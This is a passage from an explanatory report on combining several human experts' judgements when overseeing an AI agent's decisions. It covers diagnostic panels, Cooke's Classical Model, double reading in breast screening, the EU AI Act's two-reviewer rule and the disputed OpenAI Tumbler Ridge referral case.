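Kurvers and colleagues also compared three ways of ranking the diagnoses: counting every mention equally, or counting a second choice as half or a quarter of a first choice. Suppose two doctors list pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lung second, and a third lists heart failure first and a clot second. If a second choice is worth half a point, pneumonia beats the clot by 2 points to 1.5. If every mention counts equally, the clot wins by 3 to 2, although no doctor thought it the most likely diagnosis. Counting all mentions equally generally gave worse results,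 and the other two methods differed little. To prevent harm, an agent should still check for the clot, since it can be too dangerous to ignore even when it is unlikely.

### When a panel does worse than its members

*Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* (Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues, 2024) studied diagnoses by general practitioners (GPs). In one dataset, 260 GPs had each diagnosed nine written cases, and in another, 30 GPs had each seen 12 patients played by actors. The researchers formed virtual groups of three to nine GPs and took each group's most common diagnosis.

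Without computer help, individual GPs were right 63% of the time on the written cases and 48% on the acted ones. Groups did better on average in both datasets, and larger groups did better than smaller ones. But pooling lowered accuracy for one of the nine written cases and five of the 12 acted ones.

Whether pooling helps depends on how many doctors recognise the disease and whether the others make the same mistake. Suppose 40% of doctors recognise it. The most common answer among nine independent doctors is then right 60% of the time if the other doctors are spread evenly over three wrong diagnoses, but only 27% of the time if they all make the same mistake. Blanchard and colleagues found that pooling generally did worse on harder cases. This is a problem for escalation, because an agent mostly asks about hard cases.

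They also tested two ways of picking one doctor to follow. Following the group's most confident member gave slightly better results than the average GP on the written cases but not with the actors. Following the most experienced member made results worse, because GPs with more years in practice were, if anything, slightly less accurate.

Asking experts to rate each other doesn't work well either, so somebody has to test them to find the best one. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of their colleagues matched years of experience and publication records but not performance.

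### Cooke's Classical Model

In 1988, Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed a way to test experts and weight their answers. Analysts have since used this "Classical Model" on more than a hundred panels, for questions about nuclear safety, volcanoes, food poisoning and other subjects where direct measurements are lacking. It works as follows:

1. The analyst writes the target questions, which nobody can answer by measurement, and usually about ten calibration questions from the same field. The experts don't know the answers to the calibration questions, but the analyst knows them or soon will.
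2. For each question, every expert gives three numbers. The true value should have a 5% chance of being below the lowest number, an even chance of being above or below the middle one, and a 5% chance of being above the highest.
3. The analyst scores each expert's statistical accuracy, which measures how well these stated chances fit the true answers to the calibration questions.
4. The analyst scores informativeness, which is higher when an expert's numbers rule out more of the possible values.
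5. The analyst multiplies the two scores. Experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off get no weight, and the others are weighted in proportion to the product.
6. The analyst averages the experts' probability distributions with these weights. The cut-off is the one that gives this average the highest score on the calibration questions.

Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, give the formulas. Each expert's three numbers divide the possible values into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. Call these expected shares pₖ and the observed shares sₖ. With M calibration questions, the mismatch is

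D = 2M · Σ sₖ · ln(sₖ / pₖ)

The accuracy score is the probability that an expert whose stated chances were exactly right would have a mismatch at least this large by bad luck. (The method approximates it with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.) With ten questions, three experts might score as follows:

| True answers in each interval, from lowest to highest | Accuracy score |
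|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 |
| 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 |

The third expert was far too sure. Six of the ten true answers fell outside that expert's ranges, which should have contained nine. The difference between the other two experts' scores means little. Hanea and Nane treat any score above about 0.05 as good, and Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, says that ten questions can reveal only large differences.

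The informativeness score for one question is usually

Σ pₖ · ln(pₖ / rₖ)

where rₖ is the share of the whole range of possible values that interval k takes up. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, while one who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55. Experts can't get much weight just by giving narrow ranges, because informativeness usually varies by a factor of about three within a panel, while accuracy scores vary by factors of thousands or more.

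Colson and Cooke describe a panel of nine experts who estimated the damage that invasive species carried by ships had done in the Great Lakes. The experts' accuracy scores ranged from 0.45 down to about two billionths. Two experts received all the weight, 65% for one and 35% for the other. Their combined forecast scored 0.93, higher than the best single expert's 0.45, while an equal average of all nine scored 0.04.

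### What 33 panels showed

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, analysed 33 such panels from 2006 to 2015, with four to 21 experts each. Most of the experts did badly, though all were established in their fields. According to Colson and Cooke's later article on the same panels, only 87 of 320 scored above 0.05 for accuracy, and about a third scored below 0.0001.

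Averaging experts' forecasts corrected much of this overconfidence. Hanea and Nane looked at 222 combined forecasts from 74 studies. A third of the forecasts weighted the experts equally, and only 6.7% of all 222 scored below 0.05. When experts are too sure of different things, the average of their distributions covers more possibilities than any single expert's distribution. A panel can therefore correct overconfidence even if nobody knows which members are good.

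Performance weights gave a higher combined score than equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies, and a version that lets an expert's weight vary from question to question did so in 31. As a geometric average over the studies, the best expert scored 1.84 times as high as the equally weighted panel, and the performance-weighted panel scored 1.83 times as high as the best expert.

By these figures, an agent that knew who the best expert was would usually do better to follow that person than to weight everyone equally, and better still to weight everyone by skill. But in 13 of the 33 studies, the version of the performance-weighted panel with varying weights gave all the weight to one expert.

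How the analyst averages the answers also matters. Suppose one doctor puts the risk of a serious bleed between 1% and 2%, and another puts it between 9% and 10%. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 5–6%, which both doctors consider very unlikely. In 18 of the 33 studies, forecasts made by averaging the ends of ranges had an accuracy score below 0.05. Averaging the doctors' probability distributions instead gives weight to both ranges. If the highest acceptable risk is 4%, the agent should block the increase for now under either method. But only the average of the distributions shows that the increase might well prove acceptable after another test.

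The same applies when an agent wants only a best guess. In Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, which covers 49 panels, averaging the experts' middle estimates gave errors that were typically 1.46 times as large as the errors from averaging their whole distributions equally. They were 1.65 times as large as the errors with performance weights. (The paper calls this last difference a 65% reduction in error, but a ratio of 1.65 means a reduction of 39%.)

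### Do the weights work on new questions?

The score comparisons in those 33 studies used the same calibration questions to set and test the weights, which favours performance weights. The true answers to the target questions are rarely available, so researchers set the weights with some of the calibration questions and test them on the rest.

In 2008, Robert Clemen compared performance weights with equal weights by removing one calibration question at a time, recalculating the weights and checking the forecast for the missing question. Performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng later extended this test to 40 studies and found no significant difference.

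Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, and another says 20%. After five heads and five tails, they deserve equal weight, and together they give tails a 50% chance. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the first expert looks four times as credible as the second, and the combined chance of tails falls to 32%. The analyst then tests this forecast against the removed tail.

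The bias is real, but an even split between heads and tails is an extreme case. With five of each, the procedure makes the panel's forecasts look about 87 times less likely to be right over all ten tosses than they did with all the data. With six heads and four tails, the factor is only about three. Cooke's example therefore casts doubt on Clemen's result but doesn't show that performance weights are better.

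Colson and Cooke used larger test sets. When a study had ten calibration questions, they set the weights with eight, tested them on the other two, and averaged the results over all 45 possible splits. Performance weights won in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of winning that many would be about one in 1,000. In Cooke and colleagues' larger collection, performance weights won in 42 of 49 studies.

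Performance-weighted forecasts did better than equally weighted ones because they were more informative, not more accurate. In the larger collection, the average accuracy score on new questions was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. In the 33 studies, performance-weighted forecasts were about twice as informative, which corresponds roughly to ranges half as wide. Narrower ranges justify some loss of accuracy for many purposes, but when an agent must judge whether a serious bleed is possible, a range that is too wide may be better than one that is too narrow.

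Cooke developed the method and co-wrote these favourable tests, which also use the score that the method tries to maximise. Results on a different measure are somewhat reassuring. When Eggstaff and colleagues, whose work Colson and Cooke review, compared middle estimates on new questions, the performance-weighted one was closer to the truth 74% of the time.

None of this shows whether a panel beats its best expert on new questions, a comparison Colson and Cooke mention as a topic for future research. The experts do seem to differ in skill. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the experts' answers within each panel 1,000 times to see how much the experts would appear to differ by luck alone. They estimate that luck could explain the differences in only about a fifth of the panels.

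It can still be hard to tell who is best. In a study that asked 20 experts about melting ice sheets, Cooke and colleagues tried leaving out every possible set of three of the 16 calibration questions. Seven experts could each receive either all the weight or none, depending on which three questions they left out.

A clinic can calculate how sure it needs to be that it has identified its best mentor before it relies on that mentor alone. In the warfarin example, the clinic is right 90% of the time if it follows the cardiologist, who is the best mentor, 70% if it mistakenly follows one of her colleagues, and 86.8% if it takes a majority vote. It should therefore follow one mentor only if it is more than 84% sure that it has picked the best one, and otherwise take the majority vote.

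### Should the mentors talk to each other?

The doctors in all the medical studies above worked alone. Many organisations instead want their experts to discuss a case, hoping they will share information and correct each other's mistakes.

The Delphi method organises this exchange in rounds. The experts give their estimates and reasons, a coordinator shares these with everyone, usually without names, and the experts may then change their estimates. The rounds repeat in the hope that the experts will agree. If they don't, the analyst can average the final answers.

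In the "estimate, discuss, estimate again" approach, each expert first makes a private estimate. The group then sees all the estimates and discusses why they differ, often with a facilitator, but doesn't aim for agreement. Afterwards everyone makes a second private estimate, and these are averaged. One well-known protocol of this kind is IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate).

Discussion helps most when one person knows something the others don't, as the cardiologist did about the warfarin patient's ulcer, or when the mentors understood the question differently.

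In a discussion, people may give in to whoever speaks first or has the highest rank. Hanea and Nane warn of dominant personalities and of the halo effect, in which people trust someone's opinion on one matter because they admire that person for another. If five mentors are each right 70% of the time and answer independently, the majority is right 83.7% of the time. If they talk first and everyone adopts the first speaker's opinion, this falls to 70%. To match the independent majority, the discussion would have to bring out a decisive fact in about 46% of cases.

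Few mentors would conform so completely, and collecting private answers before the discussion limits the damage. It also lets the agent see who changed their mind. If the family doctor switches to "harmful" after hearing about the ulcer, the new answer probably reflects that fact. But if the doctor has heard only that the cardiologist disagrees, the switch adds little to what the agent already learned from the cardiologist.

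There is little evidence on whether discussion improves accuracy. Among Colson and Cooke's 33 panels, some experts met as a group and others had individual interviews. Meeting as a group did not correlate significantly with how well performance weights did on new questions (−0.17, p = 0.35). This was not a controlled experiment, and 33 panels are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The comparison also does not test groups that must reach a consensus, because experts in group sessions of this kind normally still give their estimates individually.

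In the mammography study, a second reader and a consensus discussion together caught slightly more cancers, but the study can't show how much each contributed. Until somebody compares the same mentors on the same cases with and without discussion, it seems sensible to collect each mentor's answer privately first and use discussion mainly to exchange facts.

### Adding a computer to the panel

Blanchard and colleagues' data also include panels whose members each had computer help. These GPs saw a list of possible diagnoses at the start of the consultation, based on the patient's age, sex and main complaint. The list raised individual accuracy from 63% to 69% on the written cases and from 48% to 57% with the actors.

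| | Written cases | Patients played by actors |
|---|---|---|
| Group of three without the list, compared with one GP with it | about equal | worse |
| Largest group without the list, compared with one GP with it | better | slightly worse |
| Most accurate combination | a group whose members had the list | a group whose members had the list |

Pooling and computer help therefore worked well together. The list's benefit grew with group size when GPs saw it before examining the patient, but not when they saw it only after making a first diagnosis. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a wrong AI suggestion misled most of the radiologists. They saw a single verdict, while the GPs with the early list saw several possibilities. A list may encourage doctors to consider more diagnoses instead of agreeing with the one they are given.

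In these experiments, the computer advised the doctors but had no vote, so the results can't show how much weight an AI member should have on a panel. They do suggest that an agent could send its mentors a list of possible dangers without revealing which dose it prefers.

### When there are only minutes

A full panel is slow. According to Hanea and Nane, workshops for the Classical Model last from half a day to three days, and the analyst must first find good calibration questions. A Delphi process adds more rounds. A clinic can't convene a full panel each time an agent proposes a new dose, but it can do most of the slow work in advance.

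For example, the clinic could test its mentors on forecasts that can soon be checked. Each time a mentor advises on warfarin, the agent can ask for a low, middle and high estimate of the patient's next clotting test result. The result arrives within days, so collecting ten such forecasts takes little effort. Hanea and Nane see no reason to assume that people who do well at one kind of task will do well at another, so a doctor who predicts clotting results well may still be poor at predicting bleeds. But these forecasts can identify mentors whose ranges are much too narrow.

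The agent can send the same short description of a case to two or three mentors at once and let them answer separately, so it waits only as long as the slowest reply takes. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a GP could consult colleagues this way. In Barnett and colleagues' study, even one extra person gave a large improvement. Where possible, the agent should ask an open question, such as what could go wrong with this patient, because the answers can reveal a danger it hadn't asked about.

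If the answers differ and there is still time, the agent can run a short version of "estimate, discuss, estimate again". It asks each mentor for the main reason behind their answer, passes any new facts to the others, and asks once more. The message should say that the patient had an ulcer in the spring, but not that the cardiologist objects. The agent should keep both sets of answers so that the clinic can later check whether the second round made them more accurate or only more similar.

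## How do organisations settle disagreement among reviewers?

Some organisations routinely have to settle disagreements between reviewers. Breast screening provides some of the best evidence on how well this works, because cancer registries record what later happened to the women. The EU's AI Act will require two people to confirm certain identifications before anyone acts on them. OpenAI faces lawsuits over its decision not to tell the police about a user whose account its systems had flagged.

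### Two radiologists and a discussion

In Norway's breast screening programme, two radiologists read every mammogram separately and score each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). If both give only 1s, the woman is cleared. If either gives a 2 ("probably benign") or higher, the two discuss the case and decide whether to recall her for further tests. They consult a third radiologist if they can't agree.

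Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, analysed the results for 487,118 women. The last column counts cancers that doctors found between screenings or at the next one, two years later:

| First readings | Women | Recalled | Cancers found after recall | Later cancers in women not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
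| Both clear | 437,096 | none | none | 2,385 (0.5%) |
| One reader flagged | 35,818 | 8,810 | 697 | 340 (1.3%) |
| Both readers flagged | 14,204 | 10,970 | 2,327 | 54 (1.7%) |

The two radiologists differed on 7.4% of the examinations. This rate is low because most of the women had nothing to flag. Among the women whom at least one radiologist flagged, the two differed in 72% of cases. Assuming both flagged the same share of women, kappa was about 0.40, similar to the figure for the HealthBench physicians.

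The discussions separated higher-risk disputed cases from lower-risk ones fairly well. The radiologists recalled a quarter of these women and found cancer in 7.9% of those recalled, about six times the later rate among those they cleared. But the initial disagreement remained a warning sign after the radiologists had settled it, because the women they cleared after a disagreement were more than twice as likely to have a later cancer as women whom both readers had initially cleared.

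Not all of the 340 later cancers indicate a mistake. Some had probably not yet formed, and some may have been in a different place from the one the first reader flagged. But about a fifth of all the women were not followed to a second screening, so some cancers are probably missing from the count.

The same data give a rough idea of how simpler rules would have performed:

| Rule | Women recalled | Cancers found |
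|---|---|---|
| Recall if either reader flags | 50,022 (10.3%) | at most 3,418 |
| Discuss every flagged case (actual practice) | 19,780 (4.1%) | 3,024 |
| Recall only if both readers flag | 14,204 (2.9%) | at most 2,381 |

Recalling every woman whom either reader flagged would have meant at least 77 extra recalls for each extra cancer found. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a late diagnosis is compared with a needless recall. Recalling only the women whom both readers flagged would have missed more than a fifth of the cancers the programme found. These comparisons assume that the radiologists would have given the same scores under every rule. But a radiologist who gives a 2 to start a discussion might not do so if a 2 led straight to a recall.

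Martiniussen and colleagues suggest an option between recalling a woman and waiting two years to screen her again. If the radiologists disagreed and then cleared her, the programme could screen her again after one year. This resembles withholding warfarin for a few days and repeating the blood test. They note that the earlier screening could produce more false alarms and more work for radiologists.

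A process for settling disagreements doesn't catch mistakes that both reviewers make. Women cleared by both radiologists later had seven times as many cancers in total as women cleared after a disagreement, because the first group was much larger.

### Third readers in Britain

Some British units send disputed mammograms to a third reader, while others hold a consensus meeting. *Arbitration cancers* (Garnett, 2011) describes a unit in the English Midlands that used a third reader, and *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration* (Robinson and Johnston, 2024) describes one in Northern Ireland that held meetings.

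| Programme | Disputed cases | Recalled | Cancer among those recalled | Cancer found, as a share of disputed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, discussion between readers | 35,818 | 25% | 7.9% | 1.9% |
| English Midlands, third reader | 5,635 | 27% | 8.4% | 2.3% |
| Northern Ireland, consensus meeting | 815 | 38% | 12.8% | 4.9% |

The Northern Irish meetings appear to have done best, but the units may have had different kinds of disagreements. If one unit's readers disagree mainly about worrying cases and another's about faint shadows, the first will find more cancer however it settles the disagreements. To compare the methods fairly, researchers would have to apply each to the same disputed mammograms and follow up the women who were cleared.

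The share of detected cancers that the readers had disagreed about also varies widely, from 3.6% in Garnett's unit to 23% in Norway. *Audit of screening-detected breast cancers with discordant interpretations on double-read screening mammography* (Batohi, Rahim and colleagues, 2013) reports 8.5% in London. One possible reason is that second readers in some units can see the first reader's answer, which would hide some disagreement. European guidelines recommend double reading but, according to Martiniussen and colleagues, don't specify whether the two readings should be independent.

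In London, the second reader spotted the cancer in 69% of the disputed cases. Two equally skilled readers working separately should each have spotted about half. The second readers may have been more experienced, or may have looked harder because they knew they were the last check.

### What AI might change

An AI system could replace one of the two readers, advise them, or take part in their discussion. Martiniussen and colleagues suggested in 2022 that AI might help with both the reading and the discussion, but noted a lack of prospective studies, which follow patients from the time of screening. A limited search found no figures on how AI reading changes the number of disagreements, or the number of cancers among women cleared after a disagreement.

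The number of disagreements between an AI reader and radiologists would be a poor measure of success. An AI reader that misses different cancers from the ones people miss will disagree with them more often, but those disagreements will be useful. Radiologists who see the AI's verdict before they decide will probably disagree with it less, partly because they will adopt its mistakes, as many did in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment.

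### A third vote or a senior judge

Researchers who test AI systems on diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, need a correct grade for each photograph. When graders disagree, some researchers take a majority vote and others use adjudication, in which another judge decides.

For yes-or-no questions, asking a third grader only when the first two disagree can give the same results as a majority vote of all three. Suppose three graders are each right 80% of the time and err independently. If all three grade every photograph, the majority is right in 89.6% of cases. If the third grades only the photographs on which the first two disagree, the result is right equally often, but the graders give an average of 2.32 answers per photograph instead of 3.

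Adjudication is more accurate if the third person is more skilled. If that person is right 95% of the time, accuracy rises to 94.4%. It can't rise above 96%, because the first two graders are both wrong in 4% of cases and the third person never sees those.

Methods for settling disagreement differ more when there are several possible grades. In *Performance of a Support Vector Machine Learning Tool for Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy*, three consultants graded 1,001 eyes on a five-stage scale, and the majority determined the final grade. If all three gave different grades, the researchers excluded the eye. Excluding the most disputed cases makes the test easier for an AI system, but an agent that needs a decision about a patient can't exclude the case.

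In *Comparison of Standard 7-Field, Clarus, and Optos Ultrawidefield Imaging Systems*, whenever two readers differed by one or more steps on a detailed severity scale, a senior grader made a separate evaluation, which became the final grade. This always produces an answer, but it relies entirely on one person in the cases that two trained readers found hard.

*Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a study in Liberia, also gave disputed photographs to a senior eye doctor. The two optometrists who graded first couldn't see each other's grades or the AI's. Each of these studies used only one method of settling disagreements, so they can't show which method gives more accurate grades.

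### Two people must confirm a match

Under Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act, organisations that use certain identification systems may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended in July 2026.

The rule covers only remote biometric identification. The European Commission's *Recital 17* defines this as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data (such as an image of their face) with a reference database. According to the Commission's *Biometrics*, this includes a system that compares stadium camera footage with a database to find offenders after an incident, but not unlocking a phone with your face or a camera at a stadium entrance that people must step in front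 of to get in. The rule also doesn't cover a system that adjusts drug doses.

The requirement for a second check does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exception could remove the check in some of the settings where a false match would do the most harm, such as an arrest.

The rule doesn't apply until 2 December 2027. An amending law, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, postponed it from 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market by the new date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole model, so a company that has lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical ones. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

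If the two reviewers disagree, the organisation can't act on the match, so each of them has a veto. Suppose a system produces 900 true matches and 100 false ones, and each reviewer independently judges 90% of each kind correctly. With one reviewer, the organisation acts on ten false matches and rejects 90 true ones. With two, it acts on one false match but rejects 171 true ones. If the second reviewer instead repeats half of the first one's wrong confirmations, the organisation acts on five false matches. That much overlap is plausible, since the system picks out people who look alike and the resemblance may fool both reviewers.

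The Act requires the reviewers to verify the match separately but does little else to keep their judgements independent. Its preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both reviewers to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. Article 14 warns about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and the operator may be especially prone to it.

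Paragraph 5 also doesn't cover organisations that ask more than two people. Read literally, it would let an organisation ask five and act as soon as any two agreed. With the reviewers in the example, the organisation would then act on about eight of the 100 false matches, almost as many as with a single reviewer. A court might well reject this reading, but an organisation that wants the protection of a second opinion should fix the number of reviewers in advance.

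### The account that OpenAI banned

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT user's account. According to press reports, about a dozen employees debated whether to tell the police, and the company decided the case did not meet its threshold of imminent and credible risk. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. The user opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

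The authorities say that on 10 February 2026 the 18-year-old user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five students at the local secondary school, and then killed herself. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the community for not alerting the police when the company first flagged the account.

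The lawsuits allege much more than these facts. Seven families sued in April 2026, and 30 people who were present at the shooting sued in September. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Canadian police. The September plaintiffs also allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators. In one September complaint, the plaintiff makes part of this claim "on information and belief", which means believing it without claiming direct knowledge.

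OpenAI denies this account of its decision. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told Bond that the head of global affairs had no part in the original decision. Kwon said that the investigations and legal teams report to him, not to the head of global affairs, and set the standards for when to contact the police. He also denied that political or public relations considerations played any role.

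British Columbia filed its own suit on 21 September. The suit relies partly on a 1976 California case about a psychotherapist's duty to warn (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). No court has yet applied such a duty to an AI company, and none had tested the province's factual claims when Sharma wrote.

The evidence that could settle these questions is in dispute. The province's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to share the user's chat history with the government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The company is also contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*). However, it has lost a bid to keep the chat logs secret (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs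 secret*).

### Credible but not imminent

The reported threshold requires a threat to be both credible and imminent. The shooting happened eight months after OpenAI flagged the account. Reviewers could have agreed that a threat was credible and still disagreed about whether it was imminent, or about whether the company should wait until it was. Whether a threat is imminent depends on the facts and the wording of the rule, while whether to wait is a question of values, since it involves weighing users' privacy against the danger to others.

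Banning the account was a middle course, but it did not give the company more time to decide. After a ban, reviewers cannot see what the user does next unless they can detect a new account.

It is unclear how much OpenAI's referral rules have changed. In a blog post from around the time of the April lawsuits, the company still promised to notify the police of "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It later said that it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but gave no breakdown (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026). Without comparable earlier figures and the number of accounts reviewed, the total doesn't show whether the company now refers cases that it would previously have kept to itself.

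OpenAI has also announced that ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking, and respond more cautiously when recent chats show warning signs of violence. These changes may reduce harm, but they don't determine when a reviewer should call the police.

### What one case can't show

People know about this account because of what happened afterwards. To judge the decision, we would also need to know how many similar accounts OpenAI flagged but did not refer, and how many of those users never hurt anyone. The Norwegian researchers could count the 340 women who had a later cancer and the 26,668 who did not. OpenAI has published no such count, and it would be hard to produce because the company seldom learns what its users do offline.

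Suppose a company flags 10,000 accounts for signs of planned violence, and ten of the users will go on to attack someone. Reviewers with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 would refer eight attackers and 999 harmless people to the police, so fewer than one referral in 100 would be right. They would also miss two attackers, and each miss would look like an obvious failure afterwards. Referring everyone would catch all ten attackers but would also report 9,990 harmless people.

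This doesn't show that OpenAI was right. The conversations may have been far more alarming than those of most flagged users, and if so, they should be compared with those of a much smaller and more dangerous group. If the investigators did recommend a referral, how often their other recommendations proved justified would be better evidence than the total number of flags. One case also can't show whether calling the police in June 2025 would have prevented an attack in February 2026.

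### Final say, dissent and feedback

The arrangements differ in who has the final say, whether anyone records dissent, and whether reviewers find out how their cases turned out:

| Arrangement | Who has the final say | Is dissent recorded? | Do outcomes reach the reviewers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | The readers together, or a third reader | Yes, in Norway | Often, but late for women they cleared |
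| Eye grading for research | A senior grader or the majority | In some studies | No, the final grade counts as the truth |
| Article 14(5) | Either of two reviewers can stop an action | The Act doesn't require it | The rule doesn't require it |
| OpenAI's referrals | The company (who exactly is in dispute) | Not publicly known | Not publicly known |

In breast screening, radiologists looking at the same images settle disagreements. At OpenAI, if the plaintiffs' account is true, people with other responsibilities overruled a recommendation the investigators had already reached, so better ways of combining the investigators' opinions would not have changed the result. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining such safety systems are the ones who profit from them. A hospital has a similar conflict of interest if a manager who worries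 about costs can overrule its doctors' objections to an agent's plan.

An organisation that records dissent can check later whether the dissenters were right. Martiniussen and colleagues could identify the higher risk after a disagreement only because the Norwegian registry keeps both radiologists' original scores. The data sheet in *Albuminuria, but not eGFR, tracks diabetic retinopathy severity and retinal ischemia* likewise has separate fields for each grader, the adjudicator and the final grade. The AI Act requires less. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the system's logs must at least identify the people who verified a match, but the required entries don't include what each person concluded.

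Screening units also use outcomes to train their readers. At the Australian service described in *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms*, staff meet weekly to compare the images of recalled women with their laboratory results. *Review of the characteristics of screen detected cancers following discordant recall* (Pillai, Khan and colleagues, 2021) examined 104 cancers in England that one of two readers had missed, partly to build a collection of subtle cases for training.

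This feedback is uneven. A reader who recalls a healthy woman can learn of the mistake soon after her tests, while one who clears a woman with cancer may not find out for two years. If readers mostly hear about their false alarms, they may become too reluctant to flag anything. An agent's mentors would face the reverse imbalance. They would hear less about doses they wrongly blocked, because that harm is harder to trace.

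A clinic could keep the same kind of record as the Norwegian programme, listing each mentor's first answer, the final decision and what happened to the patient. Harmful cases are rare, so the clinic would have to pool its records with those of many other clinics to find out whether its way of settling disagreements works.
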